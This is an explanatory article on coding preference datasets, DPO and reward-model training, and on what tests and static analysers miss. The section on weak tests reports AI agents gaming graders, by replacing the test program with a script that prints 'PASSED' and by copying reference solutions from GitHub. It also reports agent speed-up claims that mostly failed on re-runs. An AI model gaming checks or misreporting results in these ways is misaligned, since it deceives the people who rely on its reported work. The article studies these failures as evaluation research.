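# Preference datasets for aligning code-generating language models

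## What is a coding preference dataset, and how does a model learn from one?

A coding preference dataset is a collection of programming requests, called instructions, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer is better. The answers are called responses and may mix code with explanation. Developers use these datasets to train code LLMs, which are large language models that write or edit code. Most training methods need preference pairs, each consisting of one instruction, a chosen response and a rejected response.

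Suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list in place, keeps the order of the remaining items and is easy for a beginner to read. "In place" means that the function alters the user's own list instead of building a new one. Two models respond:

```python
# Response A
def remove_duplicates(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))

# Response B
def remove_duplicates(items):
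    seen = set()
    items[:] = [x for x in items if not (x in seen or seen.add(x))]
```

Response A is short and readable. It uses a Python dictionary, which removes repeats by keeping one copy of each key, in the order in which the keys first appeared. But it returns a new list and leaves the user's list unchanged. Response B does change the user's list, because assigning to `items[:]` overwrites its contents. But a beginner would probably not understand its dense comprehension (a loop written as one expression). The comprehension's condition has a side effect, because it calls `seen.add(x)`, which records the item and returns a value that Python treats as false.

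The choice between the two responses depends on the criterion, since B follows the instruction about the list better but A is more readable. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the task as a query, two candidate responses and, optionally, a criterion for choosing between them. If a dataset leaves the criterion out, each label also reflects how much weight the labeller happened to give each possible criterion.

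Neither response is both in place and readable. A plain loop that collects the unseen items and then copies them back into `items` would be both. A preference pair doesn't need to include that ideal answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that models can still learn from comparisons in which every answer is wrong. Lambert says the main reason for collecting comparisons is that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Labellers may also grade how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers commonly discard that information before training by reducing the grade to "chosen" and "rejected".

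### Correct code and preferred code

Functional correctness means that code produces the required outputs. Programmers usually check it with unit tests, small programs that call a function on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for testing a model's program instead of following the older practice of comparing its text with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

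A code LLM can give a different program each time it receives the same instruction, so a single attempt is a noisy measure. The usual score is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. The evaluator draws n programs for a problem (n must be at least k), counts the c programs that pass, and computes

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of possible k-program selections that contain no passing program. With 10 samples of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible selections, 21 of them without a passing program, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 0.917. A tempting shortcut treats the five programs as independent tries with a 30% chance each, which gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. A benchmark's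 overall score is the average over its problems.

The share of problems a model solves depends a lot on k, the number of samples it gets per problem. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Reaching the higher figure in practice requires a way to pick out the working program, as the benchmark's tests do. A user without tests has to choose some other way.

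Coding preferences are what a user wants from code or its explanation beyond correct output, such as readability, efficiency, style or obedience to a stated constraint. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) lists instruction following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and style. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) uses speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security, and also includes functional correctness. An example in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) shows why security belongs on such a list. The task is to write a function that handles user passwords. Both responses run, but one scrambles the password with a standard hashing algorithm, while the other appends it unscrambled to a text file.

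Whether a request counts as correctness or preference can depend on the test. If a test calls the duplicate-removing function and then checks the user's list, the in-place request becomes a correctness requirement, so B passes and A fails. If the test checks only the returned value, A passes and B fails, because B returns nothing. Neither test measures whether a beginner can follow the code.

Static analysis checks source code against fixed rules without running the program. A linter, which is a common kind of static analyser, may flag a variable that the program never uses or a line that exceeds a set length. Static analysers can also find some security flaws, though Paul and colleagues note that these tools mostly depend on predefined surface patterns.

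An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judges that rate one response, judges that compare two and judges that rank a longer list. The prompt supplies the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. Such judges can assess qualities for which no fixed rule exists, but *Bias in the Loop*, a 2026 audit, describes them as fragile because their decisions change with the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt.

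### From comparisons to scores

A list of pairs covers only the responses in it. To judge new ones, developers train a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give any response a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)
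```

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the chance that a labeller prefers A is σ(1.0), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%. The formula allows for disagreement, so a labeller who picks B is in the minority but not necessarily mistaken. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to rank whole models from users' votes on their responses.

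In training, the scores are unknown and the choices are known. The reward model reads an instruction x with a response y and outputs a score r(x, y). The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

```
reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )
```

With the natural logarithm, the loss is about 0.31 if the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one scores 1.0. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.31, and training adjusts the model more strongly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build the scoring model, which is to take a language model that already follows instructions and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Developers can then test the scoring model by its preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the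 chosen response the higher score.

The basic loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 12.0 and 11.0 would fit the data exactly as well as 2.0 and 1.0. Paul and colleagues add one term meant to regulate the size of the scores and another that trains the model to reproduce the chosen response.

The other property is a bigger problem for code. Giving each response a single score means the responses can be ranked in only one order, but in the duplicate-removal example A is better by one criterion and B by another. Mixed labels like these would push the two scores together, and the model would predict that either response is equally likely to be preferred, despite the real difference between them. Paul and colleagues deal with this by including the criterion in the reward model's input, so that the same program can receive one score for readability and a different one for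 memory use.

### Training the code model itself

Preference training normally comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given good responses. For n examples, each an instruction x_i with a response y_i, the loss is

```
SFT loss = −(1/n) · Σ log P(y_i | x_i)
```

where P(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the model gives to the whole response. Language models write in small pieces of text, or tokens, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It is therefore tiny for anything longer than a few words, and its logarithm is a sizeable negative number such as −40. SFT on the plain-loop answer to the duplicate-removal request would make that answer more probable. But SFT needs someone to supply the good answer, and it makes no use of a bad one.

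Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to use both responses in a pair. The developer first trains a reward model on the pairs. The code LLM then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the LLM to raise its scores. A penalty keeps the LLM close to its starting point, since the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues call this procedure complex and often unstable.

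Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the LLM directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model and without generating anything during training. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and people didn't find data and settings that made it work until about that autumn. DPO commonly follows SFT. Sivapiran and Uddin, for instance, fine-tune each model on the chosen responses alone and then apply DPO to the full pairs.

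DPO involves two copies of the model. The policy, π, is the copy in training. The reference, π_ref, is a frozen copy, usually the model as SFT left it. The derivation starts from the aim of RLHF, a high reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference. The policy that best meets this aim has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this relation to express the reward in terms of the policy:

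```
r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)
```

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. To compute it, one would have to sum over every possible response, which is not feasible for a language model. But Z(x) depends only on the instruction. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only quantities that the two copies of the model can supply:

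```
DPO loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) )
                       − log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) ] )
```

Each logarithm of a ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. The loss falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. Take a pair part of the way through training, with β = 0.1:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
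|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the reference | −42 | −37 |
| Log ratio (policy minus reference) | +2 | −1 |

The difference between the log ratios is 2 − (−1) = 3. Multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.574, so the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference were identical, both log ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69, so the model has improved on this pair by DPO's measure.

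Yet the policy still gives the rejected response a log-probability of −38, against −40 for the chosen one, which makes the rejected response about seven times as probable. This is possible because DPO measures change relative to the reference model, which gave the rejected response a much higher probability to begin with. The margin would also be 0.3 if training had lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 1 and the rejected one's by 4, making both less likely. A falling DPO loss therefore does not guarantee that the model will write responses like the chosen ones.

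Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. Because both adjustments act on the same parameters, the second can outweigh the first and leave the chosen response less likely than before. The adjustments are stronger for pairs in which the rejected response has the higher log ratio. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

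The CodeUltraFeedback paper, by Weyssow and colleagues, prints the formula incorrectly. It takes the logarithm of the difference between the two ratios, whereas the standard loss takes the difference between their logarithms. The printed version cannot be right because both ratios equal 1 on the first training step, so their difference is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. The error very probably didn't affect training, since Weyssow and colleagues used TRL, a public software library that implements the standard loss. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the correct formula.

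### Where the labels come from

These formulas are the same regardless of who or what decided that one response was better. A reward model or a DPO run will fit careless labels as readily as careful ones, so the result depends heavily on where the labels come from. Datasets for code use four sources of labels.

LLM judges are one source of preferences. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) collected more than a million pieces of feedback from OpenAI's GPT-4 on general conversations, and *CodeUltraFeedback* adapted the approach to programming. The developer pairs a response that the judge rated highly with one that it rated poorly. A judge given a readability rubric would probably prefer Response A in the duplicate-removal example.

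Running the code can give the opposite label. Miao and colleagues run a model's responses against unit tests and pair one that passes with one that fails. If a test checks the user's list after the call, B becomes the chosen response and A the rejected one, no matter how hard B is to read.

Preference pairs can be drawn from the history of software projects without anyone deliberately labelling them. A commit records a change to a project's code, and the version after the change is often better than the one before. If a developer replaced B's comprehension with a plain loop, the loop would become the chosen response and B the rejected one. Commits rarely come with a suitable instruction, so Liu and colleagues and Paul and colleagues both use language models to write one. Paul and colleagues combine commits with other sources in a collection of more than 350,000 pairs.

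The remaining source of preferences is people. On BigCodeArena, the platform Zhuo and colleagues built, users see two responses from anonymous models, try out the running programs and vote. They can choose either response, declare a tie or mark both as bad. "Both bad" would be a fair vote for the two duplicate-removing functions, but a preference pair cannot record it.

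## What do test pass rates leave unmeasured?

Passing tests shows only that a program produced the expected outputs on the inputs tested. Pass rates, including pass@k, can mislead when tests are too weak to catch wrong code, too strict to accept valid code, or don't cover everything the user wanted. They can also mislead when code is so hard to run that it gets no score or an arbitrary one.

The duplicate-removal example shows how easily a test can be too weak. A tester who wanted to allow for both A's returned list and B's altered one might write this:

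```python
items = [3, 1, 3, 2]
result = remove_duplicates(items)
output = items if result is None else result
assert output == [3, 1, 2]
```

Both responses pass the test, although the user asked for code that changes the list in place and response A doesn't do that. The test would catch this mistake if it ended with `assert items == [3, 1, 2]`. But response B's comprehension and a plain loop would produce the same list, so comparing lists can't show whether a beginner could follow one but not the other.

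Most evidence about these failings comes from benchmarks built on real software projects. SWE-bench, the best known, gives a problem report from an open-source project to a coding agent, which is a code LLM that can search and edit files and run commands. The agent writes a patch (a set of code changes), and an automated grader runs hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for unfair tests. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks.

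Two groups audited SWE-Bench Pro in 2026. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27% of the benchmark. A parallel review with five software engineers per task put the number at 249, or 34%. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) audited and repaired the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking problems that AI agents had flagged. Before a corrected instruction went into the new version, a second engineer had to solve the task from the text alone.

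| Main defect in SWE-Bench Pro | Tasks repaired or discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 247 | Correct code fails |
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 141 | Correct code fails |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 34 | Incomplete code passes |
| Instruction gives away test or solution details | 22 | Task becomes too easy |
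| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | Correct code fails |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The total is 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of the old grades were wrong. For 223 tasks, the only specific repair was to grading files, such as scripts that ran a project's whole test suite when only a few tests counted. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 157 of the 200 tasks that the AI audits flagged. Those 157 tasks are 21% of the benchmark, which is closer to OpenAI's estimate of about 30%.

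### Tests that are too weak

One discarded task asked for a new cache, which stores data so that a program doesn't have to fetch it twice. The hidden tests covered only error handling, so a patch could pass even if its read function always reported failure and its write function did nothing.

To decide that a test is too weak, reviewers have to imagine incorrect programs that would pass it, and some reviewers imagine more than others. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers named low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents named it in 4.1%.

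An agent can also pass without solving the task. The original grader ran in the same workspace the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks without changing the source code by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". They also found 351 solved tasks on which a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub, which hosts the projects. With GitHub blocked, the model succeeded on only 237 of those tasks.

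Weak tests also matter outside benchmarks. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 agent-written patches meant to make software faster. Maintainers had merged all 30, and every patch had come with a change to the tests, but 14 altered the program's behaviour on inputs the tests didn't cover.

### Tests that are too strict

A project's developers write tests to check one change, so a benchmark that reuses those tests may also enforce accidental details of that change. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the instruction said to use the name of its folder instead. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample` because the project's own fix removed the `.app` ending. The instruction didn't mention removing it. Every agent that Dan and colleagues tried on the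 original task failed. After they added the missing detail to the instruction, all five systems they then ran succeeded.

Faults like this distort comparisons most when models are strong, because faulty tasks then cause a larger share of the remaining failures. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, but Dan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion, and some of them work at Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept.

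### Requirements that no test encodes

Even a perfect score on fair tests doesn't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. To find out, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 problem reports and five models, without knowing which patches came from an AI. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection.

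METR sent maintainers nearly all the patches that passed the automated grader and counted those that failed as rejected. To check this assumption, it also had maintainers review 31 failing patches, which covered 27 problem reports. The grader had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 reports.

Reviewers disagree, so METR also needed to know how often its maintainers would reject good human work. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The automated grader's scores needed no adjustment because the human patches had all passed it.

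After this correction, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after accounting for noise in their decisions.

The correction assumes that reviewers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones, which METR couldn't check. But the gap remains under a looser definition of "mergeable". When METR counted any patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being merged, a bar that about 85% of the human patches cleared, the models' scores were still roughly half their test pass rates.

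METR also expressed the gap as task length, estimating how long a person would take on tasks the model has an even chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark take people a similar amount of time, and METR uses them only to show that the tests greatly overstate ability.

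Maintainers could give three main reasons for a rejection:

- The patch didn't solve the problem or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

Only rejections for poor quality reflect coding preferences in the sense used here. The other two reasons describe wrong code that passed weak tests, so the 24-point gap includes both unmet preferences and undetected errors. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures had shifted from failed tests to rejections for quality alone. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

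METR attaches several caveats. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Each had one attempt, with no chance to revise after feedback, whereas human contributors normally go through rounds of review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on ability, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. Some conditions favoured the agents, because METR removed stray debugging files and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The sample is also narrow. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect the project's standards or that reviewer's.

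An example from the software company Cognition shows what a maintainer can object to in code that works. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and listed the conditions for merging a patch. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program to the standard error stream. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the stream, as in this simplified version:

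```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line of the message\n";
std::cerr << "second line of the message\n";
```

The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, but Claude's version sends only the first line through it. Both versions print the same text today. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the other lines in Claude's version will still go to the screen. A test of the current output can't detect this, and the maintainer treated it as a reason to refuse the patch.

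### Turning reviewers' requests into tests

One reply to METR's finding is that benchmarks simply need more tests. A reviewer's request is often precise enough to check by running the code, and *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 303 tasks with such requests across 75 Python projects. In one task, a function that exports a table to a file should raise an error when a column has an unsupported data type. The functional test checks that an error occurs, and a separate test checks the added constraint that the error message must name the data type.

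The tasks began as comments that reviewers had made on real pull requests. A language model extracted the explicit requests, and filters removed those that no program could check. An AI agent then found another project where a similar request would make sense, planted a bug there, and wrote one test for the bug fix and another for the constraint. It also had to write two repairs, one that passes the functional test but breaks the constraint and one that passes both tests. The repairs show that the constraint requires something beyond what the bug report asks for, and that a single patch can satisfy both. People inspected every task that passed the automatic checks.

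| Model | Passes functional tests | Of those, also meets the constraint | Passes both | Passes both when not told the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 70.5% | 52.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | 64.4% | 42.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 64.2% | 39.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 46.4% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Across the four models, 644 patches passed the functional tests, but 221 of them (34%) broke a constraint stated to the model in plain words. Models complied less when the constraint was left out, but stating it lowered every model's functional pass rate, by between 0.7 and 9.9 points. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement may steer a model away from a simpler repair that would have worked. They ran each task only once per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

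The 34% comes only from tasks in which a natural-looking repair can break the constraint, because the construction process discarded all the others, so it doesn't estimate how often agents ignore reviewers in everyday work. SWE-Gate does show that tests can cover much more of a request than they usually do. About half of its tasks involve how a program reports errors, and nearly half involve data formats, metadata or types. Others involve compatibility with older code, the order of results, speed, or releasing files and memory after use. The in-place request from the duplicate-removal example would fit easily among these tasks.

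SWE-Gate answers the criticism for requests about what a program does, but not for requests about how its code reads or how its parts fit together. Its filters removed requests about naming, formatting, documentation and the tests themselves, along with anything vague. Later checks rejected constraints that prescribed a particular way of writing the solution. The objection to Claude's use of `LOG_WARNING()` would probably have failed that check, and "easy for a beginner to read" would have been removed as unverifiable. Fixed rules can check some naming and formatting without running the code. For the rest, FrontierCode has a language model grade the patch against the maintainer's written criteria.

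### Code that is hard to run

All of this assumes that someone can run the code, which may need particular software, hardware or data, or a lot of time. One SWE-Bench Pro task depended on SoftHSM, a program that imitates a security device. The test environment didn't include it, so the test never ran, and the grader counted that as a failure regardless of what the agent had written. For 253 Go tasks, the grader tried to test the entire project. Testing only the relevant parts eliminated crashes and timeouts unrelated to the patches. METR reviewed patches against old versions of projects whose automatic checks no longer worked, so its maintainers had to judge the patches without them.

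Speed is even harder to verify, because one successful run doesn't establish it. Qi and colleagues took 30 rejected pull requests in which an agent had reported a measured speed-up. They could re-run only 23, and the claim held in 6 of those. These results are tentative because each rests on three runs, and most used test workloads that an agent had built.

### Have newer models narrowed the merge gap?

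METR's study covers five models, the newest of which is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Their merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but the difference was only marginally significant. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore can't show whether the gap between test scores and merge rates was growing or shrinking.

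FrontierCode gives the most direct evidence on later models. A patch scores zero if it fails any condition the maintainer considers essential, and otherwise earns a weighted share of the remaining points. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks. By October, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53.3% on version 1.1. On the harder version 2.0, they scored 45.5% and 42.8%.

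Models have probably become better at writing code that maintainers would accept, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The June figure comes from an earlier version of the benchmark, and the later version gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, said in June that it had no plans to publish the tasks, so outsiders can't easily check its results. The scores also combine correctness with quality, so they don't show how many patches passed the tests but failed on other grounds, which is what METR measured.

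Merge rates on GitHub can't make up for what test pass rates miss, because maintainers respond to more than the code. Qi and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for agents' performance patches rose with the agent's track record in the project, from 31–37% to 70%, but found no such link between acceptance and the tests or measurements that came with a patch. A rising merge rate could therefore reflect growing trust in an agent as much as better work.

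Studies of merged pull requests have found mixed results for agent code compared with human code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers 26,283 merged pull requests, found that maintainers undid OpenAI Codex's work about half as often as human work, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The rates for three other agents were indistinguishable from the human rate. Both studies include only code that had passed review, so they can't show how much agent code reviewers reject.

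Maintainers' accounts from late 2026 also differ. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that 80% of the pull requests to one terminal library now involve AI, and writes that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right in the past year. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, is less satisfied. Lamb helps maintain the data-processing project Apache DataFusion, where open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem. Tests that an agent writes for its own patch are unlikely to expose that mistake, because the agent bases both on the same misunderstanding.

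## What can static analysis tell about a response, and what can it not?

Static analysis doesn't run the code, so it can check responses that are hard to test. It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same code. Its rules can cover layout, naming, types, documentation and security, including many things that tests usually leave out.

### How an analyser works

A few rules need only the text of a file. Ruff, a Python linter with more than 800 rules, enforces a maximum line length by counting characters. Most rules need the structure of the code, so the analyser first parses the code into a syntax tree. Each function, loop, condition and expression becomes a node in the tree, with its parts as further nodes below it. A rule describes a pattern of nodes to look for:

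```python
try:
    text = open(path).read()
except IOError:
    text = ""
```

Ruff's rule UP024 flags outdated names for Python's `OSError` exception, such as `IOError` in an `except` clause. A comment that mentioned `IOError` wouldn't trigger the rule, because a comment is not an exception handler. Python treats the two names as identical, so the warning concerns style, not behaviour.

Other rules turn the tree into a number:

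```python
def shipping(weight, express):
    if weight > 20:
        cost = 15
    elif weight > 5:
        cost = 8
    else:
        cost = 4
    if express:
        cost *= 2
    return cost
```

Rule PLR0912 counts the branches in a function and issues a warning if the count exceeds a chosen limit. This function has four branches: an `if`, an `elif`, an `else` and another `if`. A programmer could replace the three price branches with one line, `cost = 15 if weight > 20 else 8 if weight > 5 else 4`. The rule ignores conditions inside expressions, so the count would fall from four to one. The function would still make the same decisions, and the new line is arguably harder to read.

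Many security rules trace data flow, meaning the route a value takes through the program:

```python
price = input("Maximum price: ")
query = "SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE price <= " + price
cursor.execute(query)
```

A user who types `0 OR 1=1` gets the name of every room, because the database treats the typed text as part of the command. This flaw is called SQL injection. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that marks user input as a "source" of untrusted data and the database call as a "sink", where such data can do harm. The detector rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once, which makes clear which value reaches which line. It then searches for a path from source to sink, which here runs through `price` and `query`. The safe version passes the value separately,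 as in `cursor.execute("SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE price <= ?", (price,))`, so the database library treats it only as data.

Three security analysers appear in most studies of code LLMs. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) explain how they differ in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. Bandit runs a set of checks on the syntax tree of a Python program. Semgrep matches patterns that look much like the code they are meant to find. CodeQL stores the program in a database and can trace data from one function to another. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) aimed to check for 25 common types of weakness, but CodeQL covered only some of them.

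### What the warnings leave out

Weyssow and colleagues built CodeUltraFeedback partly because they think static analysis tools apply inflexible standards and often miss the nuances of instructions and responses. They provide little measurement to support this, but part of the argument follows from how analysers work.

An analyser never receives the user's instruction, so in the duplicate-removal example it couldn't detect that the user wanted the list changed in place. It also can't evaluate an explanation. A linter can check that a docstring, the description at the top of a function, has a section for each required topic, but not that the description is true or that a beginner would understand it. Instruction following and explanation are two of the five preferences in CodeUltraFeedback.

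A static analyzer's warnings can also be harmful because it doesn't take the instruction into account. BaxBench, a benchmark of web server tasks, requires each server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0 so that tests can reach it from outside its container. Semgrep warns against this setting, which is sensible advice for many programs. Lunghi and colleagues gave Semgrep's warnings to three models and told them to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. In 79 of the 83 cases where the original program had worked, the models removed the required setting anyway.

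Analysers also lack context about the running program. Paul and colleagues note that they can't catch vulnerabilities that depend on run-time information or on the other software a program uses. When faced with such uncertainty, data-flow tools tend to treat every path through the code as possible and report any route from an untrusted source to a sensitive sink, according to *ZeroFalse* (2025). If a program stores a user's text and a fixed phrase in the same list, then sends only the fixed phrase to the database, an analyser that can't track positions within a list will report a flaw that doesn't exist.

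Finally, a count of warnings treats trivial and serious problems alike. This function is a shortened version of an example from Yao and colleagues:

```python
def to_fahrenheit(temp: str):
    return (temp * 9/5) + 32
```

MyPy, a Python type checker, reports that a function doesn't declare its return type and that it tries to divide text by a number. The missing declaration is harmless when the program runs, while the division crashes it, but each adds one to the count of problems. Severity labels don't necessarily solve this. Lunghi and colleagues looked at two Semgrep rules labelled "error". Following the rule that recommends a safer XML parser helped more programs than it broke for two of the three models. Following the rule on running system commands broke more programs than it helped for all three.

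### How often are security warnings right?

Precision and recall describe an analyser's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are really insecure, so low precision means many false alarms. Recall is the share of insecure programs that the analyser flags, so low recall means it misses many of them.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human labels on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Each task targeted one type of weakness, and the reviewers checked only for that weakness. One reviewer labelled every program and another independently labelled 108 of them, with very high agreement.

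| Tool | Programs rated secure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 61% | – | – |
| Semgrep | 60% | 52% | 54% |
| CodeQL | 80% | 67% | 34% |
| Flagged by both tools | – | 76% | 30% |

Semgrep's total is close to correct because its errors nearly cancel out. Its precision and recall imply roughly 200 missed flaws and 200 false alarms. An analyser could therefore estimate fairly well how often a model writes insecure code while often misjudging which programs are insecure. Preference data needs accurate judgements of individual programs, because each pair compares two particular programs.

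Lunghi and colleagues found that accuracy also depends heavily on the tasks. They checked working programs from three models on three Python benchmarks, each with a measure of security that didn't rely on the analysers. SecEvalPlus has security tests, and BaxBench launches real attacks against the finished server. For RiskyPy they used an LLM judge. RiskyPy should suit analysers best, because its creators kept only tasks on which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution. The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, were:

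| Benchmark | Share of programs flagged | Recall | Insecure among flagged programs (precision) | Insecure among unflagged programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 3.5% | 4% | 75% | 61% |
| BaxBench | 34% | 32% | 39% | 42% |
| RiskyPy | 90% | 94% | 48% | 27% |

The last column, calculated from the published figures, matters because a developer who labels preference pairs by analyser warnings would choose the unflagged program over the flagged one. On RiskyPy that choice would usually help, although the 27% is based on only 22 unflagged programs. On BaxBench it would be slightly worse than picking at random. On SecEvalPlus the analysers flag so few programs that the developer could label hardly any pairs, and most of the unflagged programs are insecure.

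*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A human expert examined warnings on a random sample of generated projects and confirmed 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's. This suggests that precision can be respectable on some kinds of code. The audit covered only code that the tools had flagged, so it doesn't show how many flaws they missed.

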